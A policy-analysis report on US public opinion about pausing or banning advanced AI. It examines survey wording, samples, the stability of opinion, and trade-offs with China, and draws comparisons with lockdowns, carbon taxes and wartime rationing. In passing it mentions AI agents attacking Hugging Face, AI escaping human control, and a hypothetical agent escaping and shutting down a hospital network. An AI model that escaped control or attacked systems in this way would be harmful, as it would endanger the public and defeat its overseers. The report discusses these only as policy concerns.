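The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, whose full wording is in *AI Toplines* (2026), has a larger gap within a single questionnaire. In it, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, but only 59% supported letting government experts test advanced models before release. Testing is far milder than forbidding smarter-than-human AI, but the question about it included critics' fears of government influence over private companies and slower development, while the statement about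 smarter-than-human AI came with no objection.

In the survey, 84% agreed with another statement, which said that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Because the statement combined the two points, voters who doubted the risk but favored congressional oversight could not express that view.

If a poll's sample is unrepresentative enough, no wording can make the results reliable. Suppose a technology website asks its readers whether governments should pause AI, and 90% of 50,000 respondents say yes. The respondents are people who visited the site that day and cared enough to answer, plus perhaps a few hundred who followed a link from a campaign group. The poll is worthless as a measure of national opinion, and another 50,000 responses wouldn't help. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed ballots to about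 ten million people, including its own readers, and got back over two million. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The magazine predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states.

The AI Policy Institute's sample is opt-in but much better than a reader poll, because its respondents came from online panels that they had not joined to give their opinion of AI. The institute also gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of 1,007, because uneven weights make an estimate less precise. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were close. That is a fair test of the panel but not of the questions, since slanted wording would skew both polls.

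### Three choices between two policies

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the best available evidence on whether Americans prefer stopping AI development over milder rules, because it asked respondents to choose between three policies, two at a time. They could also say they weren't sure.

Under "no regulation", AI users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and AI companies would face no new rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to put safety and security measures into their most advanced models to address extreme risks, including AI helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. Under the "ban", building AI more powerful than existing systems would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved such systems safe. This report classes that as a conditional pause, but respondents saw the harsher word "ban".

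| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Guardrails beat both of the other policies, and the ban beats no regulation. This is the ranking one would expect if people see the three policies as running from lax to strict. People who most want either the strictest or the laxest policy will usually prefer the middle one to the opposite extreme. Guardrails therefore gain the supporters of one extreme when compared with the other, and can beat both even if few people rank them first.

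Support for the ban falls from 63% to 21% when the alternative is guardrails instead of no regulation. The AI Policy Institute (2026) showed different versions of some questions to different halves of its sample, but the same people answered all three of these choices. The published breakdowns list 1,007 respondents for each choice, with the same number of men, women, Democrats and Republicans each time.

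The same people answered both questions, so the fall in support gives a minimum for how many switched, even though the institute published no count of individual switches. At most 21% chose the ban both times. At least 42% of all respondents, or two-thirds of the ban's original supporters, chose it over no regulation but not over guardrails. Some may have moved to "not sure", but only 13% of the sample gave that answer in the last choice, so at least 29% of respondents, and probably more, moved from the ban to guardrails.

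When the alternative to a ban was guardrails rather than no regulation, support for the ban fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. It also fell further among university graduates than among others. Graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to choose the ban over no regulation (63% each), but only 13% of graduates chose it over guardrails, compared with 25% of non-graduates. Graduates may have more faith in regulators, or they may have paid closer attention to what had changed between the questions.

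For most voters, then, accepting a ban is not the same as preferring one. A campaigner who quotes the 63% as the share of Americans who want to ban more powerful AI is wrong. The same is true of anyone who quoted the 48% that way in January 2025, when the institute offered a similar choice and 18% preferred no regulation. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* accurately reported that the public would rather halt development than let it proceed unchecked, though a headline could easily omit the second half of that comparison.

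### What the 42-point fall leaves open

The fall does not show that voters would still prefer guardrails if they doubted that guardrails work. The guardrails in the question are supposed to keep AI under human control, but people who want a stop think nobody knows how to do that reliably. In their view, the question offers voters the benefit of a ban without stopping AI development.

The option of no regulation was also easy to reject, because putting all the responsibility on users and none on builders sounds unfair, whatever one thinks of AI. Some of the 63% may have been voting against freeing companies from responsibility.

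The institute writes that it paired each option with its strongest objection. Several of its questions do include objections, but these three don't. None mentions delayed medical discoveries, lost jobs or China. Mentioning them would probably reduce support for the ban most, since a ban would delay more than guardrails would, so the 21% could be too high as well as too low.

If respondents answered the questions in the order the institute numbered them, they had also just read a series about cyberattacks, biological weapons and losing control of AI. This might have raised support for both the ban and guardrails, but it can't easily explain the 42-point difference between them, because the same people had read the same questions. The order of the options can't easily explain it either. The more popular option was listed second in all three choices, but order usually shifts answers by only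 a few points.

The ban also covered every system more powerful than those in existence, even a better translation program. A voter who wants to forbid only superintelligence might find this excessive and choose guardrails instead. This may help explain why the 21% is lower than the 30% who told the Future of Life Institute that superhuman AI should never be developed, even though "never" is much longer than "for the time being". A voter who accepted the temporary ban might still refuse a permanent one, so the 63% does not show majority support for outlawing superintelligence forever.

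The survey took place in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That failure of a company's own safeguards could have moved some voters from supporting guardrails to supporting the ban. In September, Data for Progress found 68% support for a pause and a ban, while CBS found that very few people wanted AI stopped, but neither poll repeated the choice offered in June.

### Safety by any means, or a ban in reserve

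The institute thinks that support for the ban reflects "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". On this reading, people want AI to be safe and choose whichever listed option seems to provide that. The ban did not beat guardrails, so they are not simply picking the strictest option. They also want AI, or at least don't mind it, and guardrails seem to offer safety without giving up better AI.

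The institute's results on local data centres fit this reading. Given a choice between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no rules for AI, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the guardrails. The guardrails in this question included job protections such as retraining, but didn't address complaints about electricity bills or noise. That may be why support for the data-centre ban fell by only 19 points, compared with 42 for the ban on more powerful AI.

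TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* quotes Daniel Colson, the institute's director, as saying in 2024 that voters did not see stopping AI development as an option and wanted "some third way". The 2026 survey supports his claim that voters want a third way. But when that choice was unavailable, 63% of respondents accepted a temporary stop, by a margin of more than three to one.

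That suggests the other reading, that many voters would rather have standards but would accept a ban if standards failed or never came. Support for a ban over no regulation has risen by 15 points since January 2025, which gives this reading some support. Most of the rise was among Democrats, who went from 47% to 73%, while Republicans went from 48% to 56%. Part of it could come from a change of sample, since the 2025 poll surveyed Americans in general and the 2026 poll surveyed likely voters. If the rise is real, more people would now accept a ban if milder rules disappointed them.

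Both readings apply to the same roughly 42% of respondents, who prefer guardrails to the ban and the ban to nothing. The readings differ on how these people would react if the guardrails failed. Suppose Congress requires safety standards, every large company passes its audits, and an agent still escapes and shuts down a hospital network. Voters who see the ban as a fallback would then want it, while those who only want to feel that someone is in charge might be satisfied with a second, stricter set of standards. A pollster could test this by describing such a failure and asking respondents to choose between the ban and tougher standards.

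The reserve reading fits the answers slightly better, since someone holding a ban in reserve would choose it over no regulation. But that support would help a campaign for a stop only if voters noticed that standards had failed, blamed the standards rather than one careless company, and rejected the tougher version that some politician would certainly offer. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act have already been proposed, and as long as voters think bills like these could work, the 21% is a better guide than the 63% to how many would insist on a stop.

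## Whether support survives argument, time and cost

Many Americans who tell pollsters they support a pause on advanced AI have probably never thought about one before. Some work out an answer from what they already believe, for example that technology companies care more about profit than safety. Others say whatever comes to mind to get to the next question. These answers are called non-attitudes, and the people who give them may have no opinion again an hour later.

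A politician who votes for a stop needs supporters who will still back it when companies start advertising against it. These supporters should give the same answer after hearing the opposing case and again six months later, and should accept at least some cost. Pollsters have tested all three conditions, but mostly for AI policies much milder than a stop.

### Opinions on a law that never existed

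In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. A public in which 30% had fixed views and 70% answered at random would produce the same 65%, because half of the random answers would match by chance (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65).

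Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third just as well as their second answers did. If people had been changing their minds for good reasons, their opinions should have drifted, making the second answers the better predictor. Badly written questions are also an unlikely explanation for the instability, because people with a strong interest in an issue answered the same questions much more consistently. He concluded that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs even about issues that politicians had fought over for years.

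George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law they had invented. According to HuffPost, 20% to 40% of people gave opinions on this and other fictitious or unknown laws. In one experiment, 24% gave an opinion on the Act, but only 4% did when interviewers offered the answer "haven't thought much about this issue". In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) attributed much of the effect to the pressure interviewers create by how they ask questions and handle "don't know" answers.

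HuffPost and YouGov repeated the experiment online, with "unsure" as an option, and 15% gave an opinion. More people gave one when the question named a politician. When told that President Obama wanted to repeal the Act, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. Best and McDermott's *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* found a similar problem in experiments on a real law, the USA Patriot Act. Most Americans knew little about it, and simple changes of wording greatly changed the opinions people reported.

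In June and July 2026, 76% of American adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and only 5% had heard nothing, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But someone can read about chatbots every week without coming across a proposal to ban superintelligence. Bishop's no-opinion option is an easy way to check whether people are answering without a real view, and the results for AI are fairly reassuring. The AI Policy Institute included "not sure" when it asked people to choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, and most still picked the ban. "Haven't thought much about this issue" would make it easier for people with no opinion to say so, and pollsters should try it in questions about a pause.

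### Saying yes to everything

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. The simplest way to detect it is to present both a statement and its opposite.

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) surveyed 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. Without acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, no more than 29% should have agreed with the opposing statement. If acquiescence inflated both figures equally, true support was about 67%, halfway between 71% and the 63% who did not agree with the opposing statement.

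That correction is small and leaves a large majority. A bigger problem is that Pauketat and colleagues calculated these percentages only among people who had an opinion, so the 71% is not a share of all Americans.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey to examine who supports restrictions. People who saw more risk in AI, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to support both slowing development and banning some systems. Random answers wouldn't show this pattern, but acquiescence could produce part of it, since a person who agrees with everything will agree both that AI is dangerous and that the government should ban it.

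The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey shows the gap described earlier between bare statements and questions that include an objection. Between 82% and 86% agreed with each of three bare statements about controlling AI, the most popular being that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Support ranged from 55% to 70% for six policies presented with an argument on each side. These policies differ from the bare statements in content, so the format may not explain the whole gap, but even protecting whistleblowers, a moderate proposal, got only 69%.

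### After hearing the other side

The best test of whether support survives argument would be a deliberative poll, in which researchers bring a random sample of people together for a weekend, give them a balanced briefing, let them question experts from both sides, and compare their answers before and after. No well-known deliberative poll has covered stopping AI. The Harvard audience described earlier heard objections, but it was unusually receptive, and the study's main question was about danger.

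Questions that include a short argument against the policy are a weaker test. Of the AI Policy Institute's six policies, working with other countries on shared safety standards was the least popular, with 55% in support and 26% opposed. Republicans supported it by 49% to 33%. Respondents had just read that such agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". The question about the whistleblower bill included critics' worries about lawsuits and leaks, but only 14% opposed the bill. The China argument may therefore be especially effective, although some of the opposition to shared standards probably came from dislike of foreign influence, which the question also mentioned.

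These were safety standards, which would let American companies keep building AI. The same argument would be much stronger against a stop that applied only to the United States.

Extra information doesn't always reduce support. When the AI Policy Institute gave voters a more detailed version of its 2023 question on slowing AI, support stayed at 72% while the share who wanted to speed up rose from 8% to 15%, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The detail seems to have turned some undecided people against a slowdown without reducing overall support. But more neutral wording did reduce support for the six-month pause that year, and a well-funded campaign against a pause would not limit itself to neutral wording.

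### Asking again later

If most opinions about AI were non-attitudes, many people would answer differently when asked again a few months later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. It used a correlation to measure how stable their answers were. The correlation is 1 if the first answers predict the second perfectly and 0 if they don't predict them at all.

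| What people told the interviewers twice | Correlation |
|---|---|
| How often they use AI | 0.66 |
| Whether AI will be good or bad for the US over ten years | 0.64 |
| How much they have heard about AI | 0.56 |
| Whether they support new data centres in their area | 0.55 |

People's views on what AI will do to the country were almost as stable as their reports of how often they use it, a fact they ought to know. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people make up their opinions of AI on the spot. But the 0.64 figure comes from only 1,089 people. The other respondents had apparently answered "not sure" at least once, and they would be the most likely to have no real opinion.

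Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the two rounds. People changed their minds quickly, since random answers would have cancelled out. Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%. Perhaps opinion on data centres is easier to change because local campaigns and electricity bills give people new reasons to object.

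Annenberg did not ask about a pause. Other pollsters have repeated questions about restrictions, but with new samples each time. Pauketat and colleagues reused YouGov's question on the six-month pause a few months after YouGov and found slightly more support, at 69%. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* reports that 58% supported banning the development of sentient AI in 2021 and 62% did in 2023, so the arrival of ChatGPT in between made little difference. Sentience, the capacity to have feelings, is distinct from intelligence, so someone could support that ban and still welcome superintelligence. Support for a temporary ban over no regulation has also grown in the AI Policy Institute's polls.

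Steady totals like these can hide a lot of people switching sides in opposite directions. But they do show that majorities have supported restriction through three years in which general attitudes to AI, as measured by Gallup, improved and then cooled. Nobody yet knows how people would feel about a pause in its third year, if they had lived with its drawbacks and the danger had not materialised.

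### Losing ground to China

Donald Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, have argued that regulation would cost the United States its lead over China. Most Americans choose safety when pollsters ask them to weigh it against that lead. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% put safe development before staying ahead, while 23% put staying ahead first. The December 2025 Fox News poll, which also mentioned China, found a similar split of about 80% to 20%.

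Yet most Americans also think the United States must develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) by TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, found that 69% of voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI. The question included the claim that this could threaten America's long-term security, which makes it hard for respondents to say they aren't concerned.

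These results can all be true because people can want something without putting it first. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, when asked about their priority in AI policy, 71% of respondents chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. When asked about the government's focus, 69% chose safety reviews and 19% chose helping American companies develop AI quickly. At least 40% of respondents must have chosen both strategic advantage and safety reviews (71 + 69 − 100).

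They may not have felt any conflict. Some may think the United States can be careful and still win, or that export controls will hold China back. Others may doubt that the United States has a lead to lose. A Pew Research Center survey found that Americans are three times as likely to say China is more advanced in AI as to say the United States is, though many aren't sure. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important.

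The polling firm Change Research came closest to telling respondents what they might give up. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. Under that condition, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm had found a similar majority in a March 2025 poll, in which most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

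But voters in that poll accepted a possible loss in exchange for stricter rules. If China ignored a stop, that loss would be nearly certain. Many people might not accept that, since CBS gives the perceived need to compete as one reason so few want AI stopped completely. The 73% and the 80% are therefore good evidence that the China argument doesn't make Americans abandon caution, but not a good guide to whether they would support a stop.

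Fear of AI may strengthen the wish to compete. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite. People who see more risk may fear what a rival would do with AI. If so, a campaign about the dangers of AI could increase support for American AI weapons as well as for a pause.

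### Medicines, growth and chatbots

Americans expect better medicine from AI more than any other benefit. Across two rounds of interviews, Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. Opponents of a stop could therefore run advertisements featuring a patient whose disease AI might one day cure. Supporters of a stop could reply that a ban on superintelligence would leave today's research tools in use. No pollster seems to have asked how many years of delay people would accept.

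Slower growth may be easier to accept, because few people think AI will make the country richer. In Annenberg's interviews, 19% expected AI to be good for the economy and 38% expected it to be bad. For jobs, the figures were 12% and 58%. A clerk who expects AI to take her job would count a stop as a gain, even if an economist warned that it would reduce growth. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that voters also rank protecting the public interest above promoting innovation. They might change their minds if a stop caused share prices to crash and their pensions shrank.

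Giving up AI tools, or doing without better ones, would affect some people much more than others. About a third of Annenberg's respondents had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and 21% had not used it at all. Even among the frequent users, 63% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. They would probably be less supportive of a law that took their tools away, but neither a conditional pause nor a ban on superintelligence would have to do that.

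### How to put a price on a policy

Conjoint experiments are a better way to find out what people would trade away. Researchers ask many people to compare pairs of invented policies and choose the better one in each pair. Because the policies' features are assigned at random, any feature that makes policies win more often must itself appeal to people. Respondents also don't have to say outright how much they value safety, so they have less reason to give the answer that sounds respectable.

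Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each policy aimed either to promote innovation or to protect safety, and put either the government or technology companies in charge, at the national or international level. Before choosing, people read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in workplaces, policing or warfare, so the experiment was also a mild test of whether support survives argument.

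Policies aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than policies aimed at innovation, about 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference for safety, because in some pairs both policies had the same aim. If the researchers drew each policy's aim independently, the aims matched in half of the pairs, and safety policies won about 62% of the contests against innovation policies (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.56). That is a clear majority, though smaller than those in the American polls. Part of the difference comes from averaging over seven countries, since the preference for safety was stronger in the United States than in Brazil, South Africa, India or China.

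None of the features included a specific cost, so one person could take "innovation" to mean a cancer drug and another a better chatbot. To estimate people's willingness to pay for a stop, an experiment could vary how long it lasted, whether China joined, how many years it delayed new medicines, and how much it cost each household. Suppose, with invented numbers, that including a pause raised a policy's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points, and each $100 a year in household costs lowered it by 5. People would be willing to pay about $200 a year for the pause. No known study of AI policy has done this for a stop.

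*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* calculates a price for avoiding AI catastrophe. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person (0.01 × $10,000,000), which is more than a year of US output per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, the calculation could justify spending 5% of national output every year, depending on how well the spending works. This may show what a consistent government ought to pay, but it doesn't measure what voters would pay, especially those who think the risk is close to zero.

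### How a 65% majority could shrink

Suppose 65% of voters (an invented figure) support a pause when a pollster mentions no costs. The pollster then mentions the costs one at a time, and some supporters change their minds after each one.

| What supporters learn | Share of remaining supporters who leave | Support left |
|---|---|---|
| No costs yet | None | 65% |
| China will keep building | 20% | 52% |
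| Some new medicines will arrive years later | 15% | 44% |
| Chatbots will stop improving | 10% | 40% |

Each cost puts off at most a fifth of the remaining supporters, but together the costs reduce a large majority to a minority. A pollster who tested each cost separately would miss this, because support would stay above 50% in each test.

The result depends on whether the same people object to each drawback. The table assumes that the objections are unrelated. If everyone who objected over medicines or chatbots had already stopped supporting the pause because of China, support would stop falling at 52%, still a majority. If a different group of the original supporters objected to each drawback, support would fall to 36%. China has the largest effect in this example. If it agreed to pause too, the other two drawbacks would leave support at about 50%.

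## What people have given up against other threats

No pollster has asked people whether they would accept the sacrifices that stopping AI would realistically require, but governments have often asked people to make sacrifices against other dangers. In the spring of 2020 most people accepted orders to stay at home, and during the Second World War the British and Americans accepted rationing of food and fuel. Yet voters in Washington, one of the more liberal American states, twice rejected a modest charge on carbon emissions.

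These are all cases of costly collective action, in which many people each give something up for a benefit they all share. People are tempted to free-ride, meaning to enjoy the benefit and leave the sacrifice to others. A driver who ignores a campaign to save fuel gets the same climate as neighbours who cycle to work. Her own petrol makes no noticeable difference, but if everyone reasons this way, nobody saves any fuel.

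### Why people pay when others do

Economists study free-riding with a "public goods game". In the version used in *The determinants of trust*, four people each receive 10 units of money and decide how much to put into a joint project. The experimenters multiply the total by 1.6 and split it equally among the four. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 16 units (40 × 1.6 ÷ 4). If one player keeps her 10 and the others contribute everything, she ends up with 22 and they get 12 each. A contributor gets back only 0.4 of every unit she puts in, so a selfish player contributes nothing whatever the others do. If all four are selfish, each finishes with the 10 they started with.

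Most people don't play selfishly. Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr asked players how much they would contribute for each amount the others might contribute. About a third would contribute nothing, whatever the others gave. Half were conditional cooperators, who would contribute more if the others did.

A group with many conditional cooperators can succeed or fail depending on what its members expect. Suppose a village of ten households wants to build a flood wall. Two households will pay regardless, three will never pay, and five will pay if they expect at least half the village to. With the same households and the same fear of floods, seven will pay if everyone expects seven to, but only two will pay if everyone expects only two to.

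Cooperation usually declines when people repeatedly play games in which they can give money or keep it. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, 67% of players began as conditional cooperators, who give if others do, but only 26% of all players kept the same strategy for the whole game. One explanation is that cooperative people are disappointed by how little others give. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* instead favours the explanation that players gradually learn they earn more by keeping their money. If disappointment is the main cause, people who see others giving should keep giving for longer.

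Laws can solve the free-rider problem within a country by requiring everyone to contribute. The companies and countries able to build superintelligence could free-ride on a ban, but ordinary Americans couldn't, because they weren't going to build it anyway. A stop would therefore need the public's continued support, but unlike a lockdown, it wouldn't need millions of people to cooperate every day.

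### What people would trade for safety from Covid-19

When the British government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March 2020, YouGov found 93% in favour. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during a crisis like the pandemic for the health and well-being of the whole society. Early in the pandemic, 77% gave a rating of 6 or higher. The share was 83% in China, about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan.

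Some of these people were probably just agreeing with a high-minded statement. But in a separate test, people could have the researchers advertise petitions against lockdowns or donate $1,000 of research money to groups defending civil liberties, and their choices were related to their answers.

People were more demanding when the researchers named a specific measure. The researchers asked how many of every 100 people who would otherwise die of Covid a policy would have to save before the respondent would support it. The average answer was 49 for tracking the phones of infected people and 55 for tracking everyone's. So the 77% who were willing to sacrifice rights in general would not necessarily accept a particular sacrifice.

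Fear made people more willing to give up rights. Alsan and colleagues showed a random half of their respondents in six countries how quickly the virus could spread and overwhelm hospitals. They estimate that the extra worry raised willingness by 16 percentage points. It also reduced the number of lives a policy had to save for respondents to accept it, by 11 for tracking infected people and by 14 for tracking everyone. Respondents were also more willing to give up rights when more people died in their own region.

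The researchers summarise this with a simple model in which person *i* gives up liberty *j* when the risk she perceives, *Rᵢ*, exceeds her threshold for that liberty, *cᵢⱼ*. By the same logic, a campaign for stopping AI could gain her support by convincing her that the risk is higher, or by proposing a stop that requires her to give up less.

### How support for restrictions wore off

Willingness to sacrifice rights fell modestly between late March and mid-June 2020, by up to a fifth of a standard deviation. Covid cases and worry also fell over that period, so people may have been responding to a smaller danger rather than tiring of the restrictions.

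Other evidence suggests that people also tired of the rules. Franzen and Wöhner (2021) surveyed 400 young adults at the University of Bern for *Fatigue during the COVID-19 pandemic* and found that both acceptance of the rules and compliance fell substantially between the first lockdown and the second. An American study cited in *To what extent is alcohol consumption in social gatherings associated with observance* found that adherence fell in every region from early April to late November 2020, when the winter wave was already under way. In *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, an experiment with 1,584 people showed that making them feel more fatigued weakened their intention to follow health advice.

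The length of a lockdown seems to have affected public support more than its strictness did. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which longer lockdowns were much less acceptable, while the extent of the restrictions made little difference. In the United States, however, support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020 but then held steady until November.

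The largest of these studies to follow the same people, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, surveyed 20,475 people in the Netherlands up to six times between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of policy, while adherence stayed mostly stable. The study began nine months into the pandemic, so it would have missed any early decline.

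Americans kept supporting distancing while doing less of it. The same behavior would not harm a stop to AI development, because the public would have little to comply with. The Dutch kept following the rules but supported them less when the danger receded. Support for a stop could easily fall in the same way during a few quiet years.

### Promises to pay for the climate

Climate change resembles AI more than Covid does in one respect, because most of the harm people would pay to prevent lies in the future. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'* (Evans, 2024) reports their finding that 69% of people would give 1% of their monthly income to fight global warming. In the richest fifth of countries, the share was 62%.

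Most people underestimated this willingness. According to Our World in Data, respondents guessed on average that only 43% of people in their country would contribute. In the village example, an expectation that low would stop the five conditional households from paying.

Correcting the mistake may not help much. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) told some of their 3,653 respondents in 11 countries how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change. This had almost no effect, apart from making believers slightly more willing to voice their opinion. Learning that others would pay might do more than learning what they believe.

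A promise to give 1% of income is also much vaguer than a bill, and Andre and his colleagues warn against treating it as support for any specific policy. In *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, 1,751 Americans chose between pairs of agreements to vaccinate the world against Covid. Raising an agreement's cost from $1 to $20 per household reduced its chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points. By comparison, 1% of income is $700 for a household earning $70,000.

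The results are less contradictory than they look, because most people will pick the cheaper of two otherwise similar agreements, including those who would pay $20 if they had to. The vaccination experiment shows that people notice small costs, but it doesn't show that they would refuse to pay them.

In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) used the same method to compare cost with other features of climate treaties, surveying 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jordan (2013) gives the main results in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*. Raising household costs from 0.5% to 1% of national output reduced support by 10 points, while having 80 countries take part instead of 20 raised it by about 15. People also preferred treaties with independent monitoring and penalties for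 countries that missed their targets. In the three European countries, better design could turn a majority against a treaty into a majority for it. In the United States, it raised support from 29% to 47%.

In an earlier version of the study, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012), people who matched others' contributions in a public goods game cared more about how many countries joined a treaty. Respondents preferred rich countries to pay more than poor ones, but they wanted poor countries to contribute too.

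*Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022) tested the claim by some later researchers that other countries' policies hardly affect support, using an April 2019 survey of 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. About 53% approved of a carbon tax if their own country acted alone, and 59% did if other major economies also introduced one. But when respondents read that the tax would prevent only a few of climate change's damaging effects, other countries' participation made almost no difference. In a second experiment, which also covered the United States, raising the monthly cost to American households from $53 to $213, with similar increases elsewhere, reduced support by 17 points.

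### When voters saw the bill

In November 2016, Washington State voters easily backed Hillary Clinton but rejected a carbon tax by 59% to 41%. The tax would have started at $15 a tonne of carbon dioxide and returned most of the money through a lower sales tax. Several environmental and social-justice groups declined to support it because they wanted the money spent on clean energy and poorer communities. A 2018 proposal would have spent it that way, and voters rejected that too, by 57% to 43%. The campaign against the 2018 proposal cost about $31 million and was funded mostly by oil companies. AI companies could easily afford to spend more than that to oppose a stop.

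In France, Emmanuel Macron's government planned to raise fuel taxes by about 6.5 cents a litre on diesel and 3 cents on petrol from January 2019. On 17 November 2018 more than 280,000 people in yellow safety vests protested, many of them by blocking roads, and within three weeks the government dropped the increase. Many protesters lived where they needed a car to get to work. They were also angry that Macron had recently abolished most of the country's wealth tax, so the government seemed to be raising taxes on commuters while cutting them for the rich.

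Washington's voters refused to introduce a carbon price but later voted to keep one. In 2021 state legislators passed a law that makes large polluters buy permits, which tends to raise fuel prices much as a tax would. Three years later, voters rejected its repeal by 62% to 38%. By then the permits were paying for programmes that people could lose, such as cleaner transport, and the campaign against repeal was better funded. A stop to AI development would bring in no such money, but once in force it might still benefit from voters' caution about change.

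### Rationing in the Second World War

Britain began rationing bacon, butter and sugar in January 1940 and later added meat, tea, cheese and clothes. The United States rationed sugar from May 1942, followed by coffee, petrol and meat. Polls in both countries generally found majorities in favour of rationing. But pollsters let interviewers choose whom to question within quotas, and few people would have wanted to tell a stranger that they opposed the war effort. Black markets flourished in both countries, so many people who approved of rationing probably also cheated a little.

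Rationing seemed fair because money alone could not buy a larger ration. Rich Britons could still eat out, but in 1942 the government responded to complaints by limiting restaurant meals to five shillings. People could also see why supplies were short, since German submarines were sinking the ships that carried food to Britain.

American petrol rationing was harder to justify. Japan had seized the plantations that supplied most of America's rubber, and in December 1942 the government extended petrol rationing nationwide, mainly to reduce wear on tyres. In the western oil states, where petrol was plentiful, many drivers doubted that rationing was necessary, and some members of Congress tried to postpone it. This is the closest wartime parallel to stopping AI, because the government asked people to give up something plentiful to prevent a shortage they couldn't yet see. The government imposed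 rationing anyway and kept it until Japan surrendered in August 1945, but few peacetime governments could override that much doubt.

People lost patience with rationing and other controls after the Second World War. Britain rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which it had never done during the war, and housewives' groups protested. The Conservatives campaigned against continued controls and won the 1951 election. In the United States, a meat shortage, along with strikes and inflation, helped the Republicans take both houses of Congress in 1946.

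### How a stop compares

People were most willing to make sacrifices when they could see the harm, could expect an end, thought the burden was fair, trusted the authority imposing it, and saw others sacrificing too. The table compares the historical cases on most of these conditions.

| Sacrifice | Visible harm | Expected end | Fair shares | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns, spring 2020 | Yes | Weeks or months, people hoped | Same rules, unequal hardship | Accepted, then less so |
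| British wartime rationing | Yes | Victory | Mostly | Accepted for over five years |
| British bread rationing, 1946–48 | Mostly abroad | Unclear | Mostly | Resented |
| Washington carbon votes, 2016 and 2018 | Little | None | Disputed | Rejected |
| French fuel-tax rise, 2018 | Little | None | No | Withdrawn after protests |

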